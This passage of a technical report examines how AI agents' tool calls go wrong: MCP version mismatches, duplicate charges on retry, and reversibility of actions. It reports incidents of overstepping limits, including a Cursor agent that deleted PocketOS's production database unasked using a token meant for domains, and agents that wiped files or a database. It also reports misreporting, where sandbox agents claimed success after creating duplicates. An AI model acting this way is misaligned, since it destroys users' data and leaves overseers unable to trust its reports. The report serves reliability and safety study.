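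The two zeros in the table therefore follow from the design, provided the user gives the right street. The experiment's main finding is that the check barely affected task completion. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks with it and 66.0% when there was only one customer. The error tells the agent which detail to ask for, and the lookup withholds the candidates, but the researchers did not test these separately, so it is unclear which was responsible for the result. An agent with the full list and an instruction to ask for the street might complete as many tasks, although it could still leak data.

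The check also depends on the user knowing the street and telling the truth. Anyone who knows a customer's address can pass it, so a shop would still need to authenticate its users. The check cannot distinguish a father and son who share a name and an address. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers a possible standard way to run such a check, because it lets a server respond to a tool call by asking for more input before completing it.

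A developer can instead place the check between the agent and the action. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested a gate that scores each candidate record and allows the call only if the best score is high enough and clearly ahead of the second. They tested five models on 60 office tasks, and no agent chose the wrong tool. Agents without a gate acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs. Adding a gate eliminated these errors but reduced the share of completed tasks from about 74% to between 26% and 32%.

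Both figures need some caution. The agents without a gate had to act, so they could not ask even if they noticed a problem. Their errors were also concentrated in a few kinds of task. They made none with similar customer accounts, but their error rate was nearly 100% when they had to identify a meeting by its time. The simpler gate stopped the agent from acting in 68.3% of runs, although only 8.3% involved requests that nobody could have resolved without asking. This kind of gate also needs access to the competing record, so it would not have helped with the shop's original lookup.

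The right lookup depends on who is asking. The office agent works for an employee who is already allowed to see every customer's record, so `find_customer` can list both Maria Kellers with their addresses. Checking the caller's street would suit a public help desk better, but Maria has just moved. Her new address in Leeds will not match the York address on file, so the help desk has to ask for her old street.

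## Effects that depend on defaults and settings the agent does not see

Even when an agent has the right tool, the right record and correct arguments, the effect of its call can depend on something the call leaves out. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, demonstrate this with GitHub's MCP server, which agents can use to create repositories, the online stores that hold a project's code. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 of the server both accept this call:

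```json
{
  "name": "create_repository",
  "arguments": {
    "name": "project-x"
  }
}
```

The call omits the tool's optional `private` parameter. Version 1.4.0 then creates a private repository, while version 1.3.0 creates a public one. Kim and Kang confirmed this by running both versions unmodified and recording the requests each sent to a local stand-in for GitHub.

GitHub changed the default to private in June 2026, which is the safer choice. But if a model reads the definition from 1.4.0 and omits `private`, relying on the new default, and version 1.3.0 runs the call, the repository will be public. An agent that checks the visibility while the repository is still empty can correct the mistake. If its next call uploads the company's code instead, anyone can copy it, and making the repository private later won't remove those copies.

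### How a pending call reaches another version

An MCP call does not identify the server release whose definitions the model read. Routine maintenance between when the model writes a call and when a server runs it, for example while the harness waits for a person's approval, can change which version receives the call.

One such event is a gradual update. Companies often run several copies of a server behind a load balancer, a program that distributes requests among them, and replace the copies a few at a time. Until they finish, both versions are in use. Kim and Kang put two copies of each GitHub version behind a load balancer that ignored the content of the calls. Whenever the model had read the newer definition but an older copy ran the call, the call requested a public repository. Routing each session's requests to the same copy removed the mismatch.

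An operator may also return to an earlier version because the new one has a fault. In another test, a model wrote the call from the 1.4.0 definition, and the researchers held each call until Kubernetes, a system for running and replacing copies of a program, had restored version 1.3.0 everywhere. Every held call was then a request for a public repository. The server's address had stayed the same, so the harness had no obvious sign of the rollback.

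Reconnecting can have a similar effect even if the tool's behaviour hasn't changed. With a server called OpenClaw, a model wrote a request to list tasks during an empty session. After a reconnection, the same request went to a different session and returned that session's task in all three runs.

MCP servers can notify the harness when their tools change, but this may not help a call that is already waiting. Kim and Kang tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented tool that had a default recipient. The model wrote a call without naming a recipient, and while the call waited for permission, an update changed the default and the server sent its notification. The harness kept the model's original arguments, and all 12 held calls took effect under the new default. A person who approved such a call after reading the old description would have approved a different action from the one taken.

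These experiments show that the reversal can happen in ordinary software, but they don't measure how often it does, because the researchers chose tools whose behaviour had changed and arranged the timing. In practice, the reversal happens only if an agent omits the affected argument and the version changes before the call runs. That is probably rare for a call that runs within a second, and more likely for one that waits overnight for a manager's approval.

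### When an explicit argument is enough

If the agent writes `"private": true`, both GitHub versions create a private repository, because a default applies only when the argument is missing and both versions interpret `true` the same way. In the test with mixed copies, the explicit argument kept the repository private even when an older copy ran the call. A developer can make this more reliable by marking the parameter as required, so that the model has to choose a value. The model may still choose badly, but a person reviewing the call can see the choice.

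An explicit argument works only if the version of the tool that runs the call supports it. Version 2.0.0-beta.32 of Microsoft's MCP server for its Azure cloud service added a parameter called `public-network-access`. It defaults to false, so a new data store does not accept connections from the public internet. The previous version, beta.31, lacks this parameter and turns public access on. Kim and Kang tested both versions with 30 resource names, omitting the argument each time, and found that the older version always requested public access and the newer one never did.

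Adding `"public-network-access": false` would not reliably fix this, because beta.31 has no code that acts on it. If the older server rejects unknown parameters, the call fails safely. If it ignores them, the agent gets a publicly reachable data store even though it asked for public access to be disabled.

Some differences between versions of a tool do not appear in its arguments. DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, has a read-only mode that should prevent changes to the database. Version 0.22.2 let one kind of call make changes in that mode, but version 0.22.6 rejects the same call. The tool's definition is identical in both versions, so comparing definitions would not reveal this.

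| Call | Version the model read | Version that ran the call | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, `private` omitted | 1.4.0 | 1.3.0 | public repository instead of a private one |
| GitHub, `private` set to true | 1.4.0 | 1.3.0 | private repository, as intended |
| Azure, network setting omitted | beta.32 | beta.31 | public access on instead of off |
| Azure, network setting set to false | beta.32 | beta.31 | uncertain, since the older version does not use the setting |
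| DBHub, a write in read-only mode | 0.22.6 | 0.22.2 | database changed instead of call rejected |

### Tying a call to the version the model read

In Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, the harness records which version of the server supplied the definitions when the model wrote the call. A gateway between the harness and the servers then sends the call to that version while it is available. Once the operator has retired that version, the method allows one replacement, because otherwise every pending call would be rejected. The replacement is allowed only if the harness recorded it when the model wrote the call, the original version has finished or resolved all its outstanding work, and the replacement does nothing the call did not permit.

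To check the last condition, a program derives a summary of the replacement's possible effects from its source code. For a replacement version *e* and a call *i*, the method requires

Actual(*e*, *i*) ⊆ *S*(*e*, *i*) ⊆ *C*ᵢ.

*C*ᵢ is the set of effects the call permits, such as creating `project-x` as a private repository. *S*(*e*, *i*) summarizes what the replacement might do with these arguments, and Actual(*e*, *i*) is what it would do, limited to the kinds of effect the analysis covers. The program checks that everything in the summary is permitted. It cannot check that the summary is complete, so for that it relies on people having reviewed the analysis properly.

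Suppose version 1.4.0 is no longer available and 1.3.0 is the recorded replacement. If the call gives only a name, the summary contains "create a public repository". The gateway rejects the call because that is not in *C*ᵢ. If the call includes `"private": true`, the summary contains only the creation of a private repository, so the call can go ahead. Kim and Kang ran three calls of each kind under four policies.

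| Policy after version 1.4.0 is retired | Completed with `private` set to true | Completed with `private` omitted | Requests for a public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| reject every call to 1.3.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| allow every call to 1.3.0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The method let the harmless calls finish without a new approval. Because there were so few calls and the outcome follows from the design, this shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how useful it is in practice. The main drawback is that someone has to write an analysis for each tool. Kim and Kang wrote four analyses, which together handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes. The other three were DBHub releases in which the developers had reorganised the code, and a person had to look at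 them. In a deployment across three cloud machines, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a call when calls ran one at a time. With 32 calls at once, throughput fell to 63% of the unprotected level.

Most developers would do better to start with explicit arguments, which take almost no effort to add. But explicit arguments do not control which version of a tool runs the call. When Kim and Kang prompted models to write safe values explicitly, nine of 16 completed calls still went to a different version from the one the model had read. The mismatch did no harm when both versions supported the argument, but explicit arguments would not solve the Azure and DBHub problems.

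### The PocketOS deletion

The effect of an operation can also depend on the interface used to request it. In April 2026, customers of the cloud hosting company Railway had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, the storage that holds a database, if they deleted it through the web dashboard. When a program requested the same deletion through Railway's API, the volume was deleted immediately.

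PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database this way. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which draws on Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

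To do this it needed an API token, a piece of text that authorises requests. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a reposted trade-press report, adds that PocketOS had created this token to manage custom domains, the web addresses of its sites. The agent used it to send Railway a single instruction:

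```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's API did not require confirmation. The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups in Railway's dashboard, and the most recent copy PocketOS could use was three months old. Crane spent a day helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

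Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery and describes it as apparently complete.

Crane and Railway give different accounts of the backups. Crane said that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume destroyed both. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The recovery shows that a usable copy survived, but Abdelwahab does not specify which one Railway used. PocketOS could not restore the data itself, so the deletion was irreversible for the agent and its user, although Railway could reverse it.

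### What the agent got wrong and what the interface made worse

When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the call. But the call is consistent with the explanation, because its only argument is the volume's ID, which does not indicate whether the volume belongs to staging or production. If the API had also required the environment's name and the agent had written "staging", the server could have checked the name against the volume and rejected the request.

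The agent's use of the token was a separate mistake. PocketOS had created the token for managing domains, not deleting storage, so the agent should not have used it this way even if the volume had belonged to staging. The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, but the rule was plainly meant to prevent destructive actions the user had not requested.

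Railway's interface made the loss from these mistakes much larger. The token gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab points out that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice clear. A token limited to staging should have blocked the deletion, but one limited to production might not have, because these limits determine where a token works rather than which operations it allows. An agent holding a token for production domains might still have been able to delete a production volume.

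Railway's API documentation had warned that the call used in the PocketOS deletion "will permanently delete the volume and all its data." On 13 April, less than two weeks before that deletion, a customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) after using the same call on the wrong one of two volumes and losing a production database. A Railway employee quoted the warning and replied that the deletion was immediate and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

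An agent that had read that warning would have learned that the deletion was permanent. The quoted sentence would not have corrected its guess about staging, because it doesn't cover which environments use the volume. The earlier case is also a reason not to blame the PocketOS loss on the agent alone. Abdelwahab argues that people, unlike agents, understand the difference between production and staging, but antjanlaban's post describes a person choosing the wrong volume and doesn't mention an agent.

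| What went wrong | What could have prevented or limited the damage |
|---|---|
| the agent deleted a volume to fix a credential problem | asking the user first |
| it assumed the volume belonged only to staging | looking up where the volume was in use |
| it used a token meant for managing domains | asking for suitable access |
| the token worked across the whole account | a token limited to staging |
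| the API deleted the volume at once | the 48-hour period that the dashboard already had |
| the backups became unavailable too | backups that PocketOS could restore independently |

Railway's *Changelog #0288* confirms that volumes deleted through the API now have the same 48-hour recovery period as those deleted in the dashboard. Abdelwahab reports that the company also delays the deletion of backups. An agent could still delete the wrong volume, but its user would have two days to notice and restore it.

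### A move that may have become a rename

The state of a file system can change the effect of a command in a similar way. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent could not rename its own working folder, so it proposed creating a new folder beside it and moving the files there. It ran a command to create the folder, then this one to move the files:

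```text
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The files disappeared, and the agent could not find them. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and links to Gupta's bug report and session record.

According to Gupta, as retold in the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the folder had failed and the agent never checked. Windows then used the missing folder's name, "anuraag_xyz project", as the new name for each file, so each file overwrote the previous one until only the last was left.

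The Windows `move` command can both move and rename a file, so the effect of `move notes.txt ..\archive` depends on what already exists at `..\archive`. The file moves into `archive` if that is an existing folder, but if nothing exists at that path, the file moves to the parent folder and is renamed `archive`.

| What exists at `..\archive` | What happens to `notes.txt` |
|---|---|
| a folder | it moves into the folder and keeps its name |
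| nothing | it moves up one level and becomes a file called `archive` |
| a file | it replaces that file, normally after Windows asks for confirmation |

According to Microsoft's documentation of the command, Windows skips the confirmation by default when the command runs inside a batch script, which is a file of commands. The documentation does not describe what happens to a file when the destination folder is missing, although Gupta cited it for that. GeeksforGeeks reproduces the command's built-in help text, which confirms that a user can rename a single file while moving it.

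But Gupta's agent tried to move all the files at once. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter reported that Windows rejects such a command with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another claimed that Windows would create the missing folder. A third pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project", and that no such file appeared in the session record. Gupta had warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

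The loss is credible, and so is the finding that the agent went ahead without checking that the folder existed. But the command shown above probably did not overwrite the files in the way Gupta described. Commands that moved the files one at a time could have overwritten them if there was no confirmation prompt.

Ending the destination with a backslash, as in `..\archive\`, removes the ambiguity. A commenter in the same discussion showed that Windows then accepts the destination only if it is an existing folder, and otherwise reports that it cannot find the path. Like `"private": true`, the backslash makes the agent's assumption explicit in the command, so a false assumption produces an error instead of an unintended effect.

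### Links and databases mistaken for disposable copies

On Windows, a junction is a link that looks like a folder but leads to one stored elsewhere. A program that deletes a folder's contents may follow the junction and delete the original files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that treated junctions as ordinary folders while rebuilding a test environment for stock-options analysis software, and deleted the project's live files through them. It also damaged the project's Git repository beyond recovery, so the developer could not restore the files from its history.

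The agent, Claude Code, reportedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself. The explanation is plausible, but all these reports appear to rest on one developer's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* noted in September 2026 that the Reddit post containing that account had been deleted.

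Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports a July 2026 case from another developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's production database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, and ran `prisma migrate diff`. "Diff" normally refers to a comparison, which suggests that the command changes nothing.

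One of the command's settings, `--shadow-database-url`, takes the address of a temporary database. Prisma empties this database and rebuilds it from the project's migrations, a saved series of changes to the database's structure. The agent supplied the address of the production database. The address was valid, so Prisma emptied that database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. This reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared because the outdated migrations did not include them.

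The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources. Antipov attributes the loss partly to the agent's unrestricted access, but the setting's name was also a poor warning because "shadow" does not indicate that Prisma will erase whatever database it is given.

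## Retries that repeat an action

A call with the right tool, record and settings can still do damage if it runs twice. Suppose the office agent also has a tool called `create_charge` and uses it to charge Maria Keller £80 for a delivery. The call times out, which means the harness stops waiting before a result arrives. The request may have been lost on the way to the payment service, the service may have charged Maria but its reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and go through later. The agent sees the same timeout in every case. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes this as a general problem for programs that use a network, where the caller doesn't know whether it is safe to retry after a connection breaks partway through an exchange.

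If the request never arrived, the agent has to send it again or the shop won't get its money. In the other two cases, sending it again charges Maria twice. Similarly, retrying `send_email` is necessary if the first attempt never arrived, but otherwise it sends a duplicate email.

A careful agent checks Maria's charges before it retries. If the first request went through and only the reply was lost, the charge is on the list and the agent can see that it shouldn't retry. But if the request is still being processed, the charge may not be listed yet, so the agent could retry and charge her twice.

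| Seconds after the first call | What the agent does or sees | What happens at the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sends a charge of £80 | the request waits in a queue |
| 30 | gets a timeout | the request is still waiting |
| 35 | lists Maria's charges and finds none | the request is still waiting |
| 40 | sends the charge again | Maria pays £80 |
| 45 | tells the user that Maria has paid | |
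| 90 | | the first request goes through and Maria pays another £80 |

The list the agent read at 35 seconds was accurate. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a query can report the current state correctly while an older request is still in flight.

### A sandbox that records every effect

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, asks whether the model, the harness or the tool should prevent such duplicates. To find out, Li built LIMBO, a sandbox that simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents in it carry out ordinary office tasks from 12 templates, such as billing several customers or announcing a release on two platforms.

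In most runs, the sandbox makes one call go wrong in one of 12 ways. With some, such as a rate limit or an outage, the agent can see that nothing happened. Others hide the outcome. A request may time out before or after it takes effect, or return a server error even though it succeeded. A batch may stop halfway, or the network may deliver one request twice. The sandbox has a simulated clock, so a request can also arrive 90 seconds late without a real wait.

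Li tested nine models from five providers in a minimal harness, and some of them also in three production harnesses (Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Hermes). The experiments totaled 25,930 runs. A program graded each run against a ledger of every effect, including those the agent later undid. A double charge followed by a refund therefore counts as a duplicate, although a check of the final balance would not reveal it.

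### Why checking first cannot always work

Li proves that no agent can rely on checks alone if a request may be delayed for an unknown time. When the first request has vanished, an agent can get the charge made only by sending the request again. An agent that always gets it made within *T* seconds of the timeout must therefore resend the request within those *T* seconds.

In a second case, the first request is delayed rather than lost, and it goes through δ seconds after the timeout, where δ is longer than *T*. Until then, every check the agent can make returns the same result as in the first case, so it acts the same way and sends the charge again within *T* seconds. The delayed request then goes through as well.

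Li also allows for a lag λ between an effect and its appearance in a list. He states that an agent certain to finish within *T* in the first case is certain to create a duplicate in the second for every δ > *T* + λ. Checking for longer before retrying does not solve the problem, because a request can take longer still. An agent that checks for ten minutes will fail when a request takes eleven. The argument has the same form as Zhao and colleagues' proof about hidden records, in which an agent also faces two situations that it cannot tell apart.

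The proof still leaves the agent a few options. If the service guarantees that every request takes effect within some time Δ or not at all, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. None of the tools in the sandbox has such a guarantee, and Li writes that few real services document one. The agent can also leave the task unfinished and either ask a person or report that it doesn't know whether the charge went through.

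A status query that shows pending requests also lets an agent tell the two cases apart. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) gives agents a similar tool for payments, which returns "unknown" until a payment has settled or failed. Three Gemini models used it in 99.6% of runs without being told to prefer it, and they took an irreversible action too early in 0.4%. Models may therefore handle slow requests well if a tool shows that the outcome is still open.

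### How a key makes a retry safe

An idempotency key lets the agent retry a charge without first finding out whether the original request went through. The agent creates a label, such as `keller-delivery-17`, and sends it with the first request and every retry. In the timeline above, the retry at 40 seconds charges Maria, and the service records the key. When the first request gets through at 90 seconds, the service recognises the key and returns the earlier result without charging her again.

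Li's second proof covers the general case, whether the first request vanished, succeeded, arrived late or arrived twice. The service executes each key at most once, so there can't be two charges, and the agent retries until it gets an acknowledgement, so there is at least one. For a batch, the service must also resume an interrupted request where it stopped.

A service can use an idempotency key to recognize a retry only if the first call carried the same key. If the agent adds a key only when it retries, or generates a new one for the retry, the service can't connect the two calls, and both can take effect.

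The service must also reserve the key while a request is in progress, not just remember finished requests. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) models a service that checks the key only when a request arrives. The retry goes through because the service finds no finished request, and then the delayed original also completes because the service doesn't check the key again. A service can also lose a key by saving it separately from the effect. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) identifies this gap from the code of a system that logs agents' calls. The system writes the log entry before marking the key as used, so an error between the two steps frees the key, and a retry would log the same call again.

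According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a retry with a deleted key as a new request. An agent that waits over a weekend for an approval and then retries could charge the customer twice. The API also rejects requests that reuse a key with different parameters, such as when an agent reuses Maria's key for another amount.

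Version 1 also saves the first response even if it is a server error, and returns that error on every retry. An agent that follows Li's rule of retrying until it gets an acknowledgement would never get one, and might try a new key, which would remove the protection against repeating the action. Version 2 tries to complete the failed work instead. There is no finished standard for any of this. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes one for web services, but it was still a draft when they updated it in October 2026.

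### What the models did

Six of Li's nine models count as frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Two others are weaker. He left the ninth, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs. At the start, only two of the sandbox's 11 kinds of non-idempotent write accepted an idempotency key.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
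|---|---|---|---|
| it took effect, but the reply went missing | timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| it took effect, but the server reported an error | server error | 8% | 47% |
| it took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| the network delivered it twice | success | 74% | 75% |

In the first two rows, an immediate check can show whether the action went through. Frontier models nearly always checked after a timeout but did so less often after a server error, perhaps because an error looks more like a definite failure.

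The same habit failed when the request was slow. The agents checked, found nothing and sent it again. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before retrying ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of them involved a list that shows new entries only after a documented delay. The agents waited out that delay, counting from the error, but the request had not yet taken effect, so the list could not show it. Of the 84 runs in which the agent never retried, only 1% had a duplicate.

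Rates for the frontier models ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one run that Li prints, GPT-6 Astra avoided a second LinkedIn post by asking the on-call operator. Claude Opus 5.5 faced the same fault in the same task, checked LinkedIn and then posted a duplicate.

The 74% rate for double delivery mainly reflects how many of the affected calls could not take a key. The agent gets an ordinary success message, so it has nothing to react to, and only a key on the first call could have helped. This explains why the frontier models all scored between 74% and 75%. A sandbox where more calls could take a key would have produced a lower rate.

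Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in duplicates that his statistical model explained. One factor was the tool's contract, which is what the tool guarantees, including whether it accepts a key and how soon a list shows a change. When a check could show whether the action had already happened, the choice of AI model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the contract for 30%. When a check couldn't show this, the contract accounted for 81% and the choice of AI model for 8%.

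Frontier models duplicated only 13% of writes that no tool could look up, compared with 28% to 31% of non-idempotent writes that they could look up. When they could not check, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. This finding comes from a single social media platform, with an operator who always knew the truth and replied within 15 simulated minutes. It still suggests that a list that omits pending requests can give an agent false confidence.

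### Offering a key on every write

Li then added an idempotency key parameter to every non-idempotent write, explained it in the tool descriptions and changed nothing else. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates, few writes accept keys | Duplicates, every such write accepts a key |
|---|---|---|
| the reply went missing | 9% | 4% |
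| the server reported a false error | 21% | 6% |
| it took effect late | 61% | 9% |
| a batch timed out halfway | 25% | 0% |
| the network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, without being told to. The remaining duplicates fit the conditions of the proof. When a request was slow and the agent retried with its original key, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two cases an agent changed the key for the retry, and the action ran twice in both.

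This is strong evidence that agents will use keys if they can, but the simulated services always honour keys. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks with a lost reply, and the service recognised keys in only three of them. Attaching a key to every write lowered the share of runs with a duplicate only from 53% to 45% across all 12 tasks, though there were no duplicates on those three.

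Agents can also retry with the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a call had timed out, gave them its original key and explained exactly what that key guaranteed. They also showed the models a second key that was useless for this call. When the prompt labelled the second key "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the second key in 11 and did not retry in the other 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna used the original key 39 times. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right every time. All three models ran with reasoning off, so Luna might do better with it on.

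A harness can avoid both problems by choosing and attaching the key itself, with one key for each intended action. But it has to identify which calls belong to the same action. If a user wants to charge Maria £80 twice, the two calls look exactly like a retry.

Waiting is a viable alternative only if delays are short. In a further test, Li had the harness hold back each retry for a fixed time and then check. When slow requests always took 90 seconds, holding retries for two minutes completed the task without duplicates in 99% of runs, compared with 91% for agents that could use keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, holding retries for an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Agents with keys succeeded in 92% of runs and took under a minute.

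### What the harness changed

The choice of harness made little difference. Agents in the three production harnesses created duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for the same models in the minimal harness. Li restricted every harness to the sandbox's tools and added the same instructions to each, which removed some of the differences a developer would meet in practice.

Client software in an agent harness often repeats a failed request automatically, before the model sees any error. When Li added up to three automatic retries, the share of runs that completed the task without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. The models would usually have checked whether the first request had worked before trying again, but the software retried before they could. Developers should therefore switch off automatic retries for writes that don't accept an idempotency key.

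Extra protection can also increase duplicates. Li tested a guard that checks whether a write has already taken effect before allowing an identical one, and that tells the model about this check. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about slow requests in 3% of cases instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The model apparently relied on the guard, which could not detect pending requests either.

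### Reports of success after a duplicate

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. In 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing in the report's field for actions with uncertain outcomes. A user who read such a report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

Not all of these reports were careless. Many of the duplicates came from double delivery, where the agent saw only a success. Others, like the second charge in the timeline, may not have existed yet when the agent wrote its report. After a timeout, though, the agent has enough information to warn the user that its first request may still be pending. For example, it could write, "I charged Maria £80, but an earlier attempt timed out and may still go through," so that the user can check her account the next day.

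Agents did not seem to take more care with actions they couldn't undo. After an unclear error, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How the other studies compare

Li describes two earlier studies of the same problem. In Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. In the other, IdempotencyBench, Sanjana Gopnal Swamy tested scripted agents instead of language models and concluded that prompting is the wrong place to prevent duplicates. Sun's blind retry rate looks much worse than the 0.5% for Li's frontier models, but differences in models, tasks and instructions could all contribute to that gap.

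In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a wrapper that checks before each retry and attaches a key. They used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison favors the wrapper, because the unprotected agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. A similar check barely helped the frontier models Li tested, because they already checked on their own.

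In a separate test on one task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with a version that checks but never retries. Duplicates occurred in about 28% of runs with the full wrapper and 20% without retries, and the version without retries also completed slightly more tasks. The difference is small and comes from a single fault level, so it may be noise. But it fits Li's finding that agents that don't retry rarely create duplicates.

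GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently in two studies. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, it had to make a single decision after a timeout, with no key available and a label warning that the evidence was weak. It declined to retry all 128 times. In Li's sandbox, it had up to 40 calls to finish a whole task, and it created a duplicate in 65% of runs with a slow request. An agent may be more likely to retry an unresolved step when it has a whole task to finish.

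### Limits of the sandbox

These percentages don't measure how often agents charge real customers twice. Li caused the faults on purpose, and runs without a fault had no duplicates. The real rate depends on how often requests time out and how often a slow request still goes through, neither of which LIMBO measures. The tasks come from only 12 templates, and Li chose the range of delays in the waiting test.

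The instructions probably made the agents more careful than they would be in an office, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Few users would add that to a request like "charge Maria for the delivery". Li reran the same tasks on six models without that sentence.

| Kind of fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
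| a check could settle it | 12% | 22% |
| the request was slow | 58% | 71% |
| the network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

In the first row, most of the change came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%. The rate for the frontier models, which mostly check without a reminder, rose only from 4% to 7%.

The tool descriptions also affected the rate of duplicates. When Li deleted every statement about how soon a list shows new entries, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Without those statements, the agent had no guidance on how long to wait before trusting a list. Adding a warning to each write that it was not idempotent did not help; the rate was 24%. The warning identified retries as dangerous but gave the agent no way to find out whether the first request had gone through.

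## Which actions can be undone, and how tools say so

Li's agents were no more careful with irreversible writes than with reversible ones. To take more care, an agent or its harness has to know before a call whether anyone could undo it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out three requirements for exact restoration. The earlier state must exist in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the change. The agent or its user must already have the access to write it back without anyone else's help. Finally, no one outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

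| Action | Is the earlier state saved? | Can the agent or user write it back? | Has an outsider acted on the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit to a private file | yes, if the harness copied the file first | yes | no |
| mistaken refund of £80 to Maria | yes, in the payment history | only with a new charge, which Maria may have to approve | yes, the money has reached her |
| deleted customer record | only if there is a trash folder or backup | from the trash, yes; from a backup, perhaps not | perhaps, if a delivery firm has removed her too |
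| sent email | nothing to save, since the call only adds a message | no, the message is in someone else's inbox | yes |

Only the file edit clearly meets all three requirements. Charging Maria again would only compensate for the refund, and the deleted record may or may not meet the requirements. In the Railway case a backup existed, but only the hosting company could restore it.

### What a better model cannot change

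Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, reach a similar classification by studying a different problem, in which users change their minds while the agent is working. For example, someone planning an indoor dinner might switch to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal. How hard it is to accommodate the change depends on what the agent has already done.

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with the new request |
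|---|---|---|---|
| idempotent | changes nothing outside the conversation | reading a file | none |
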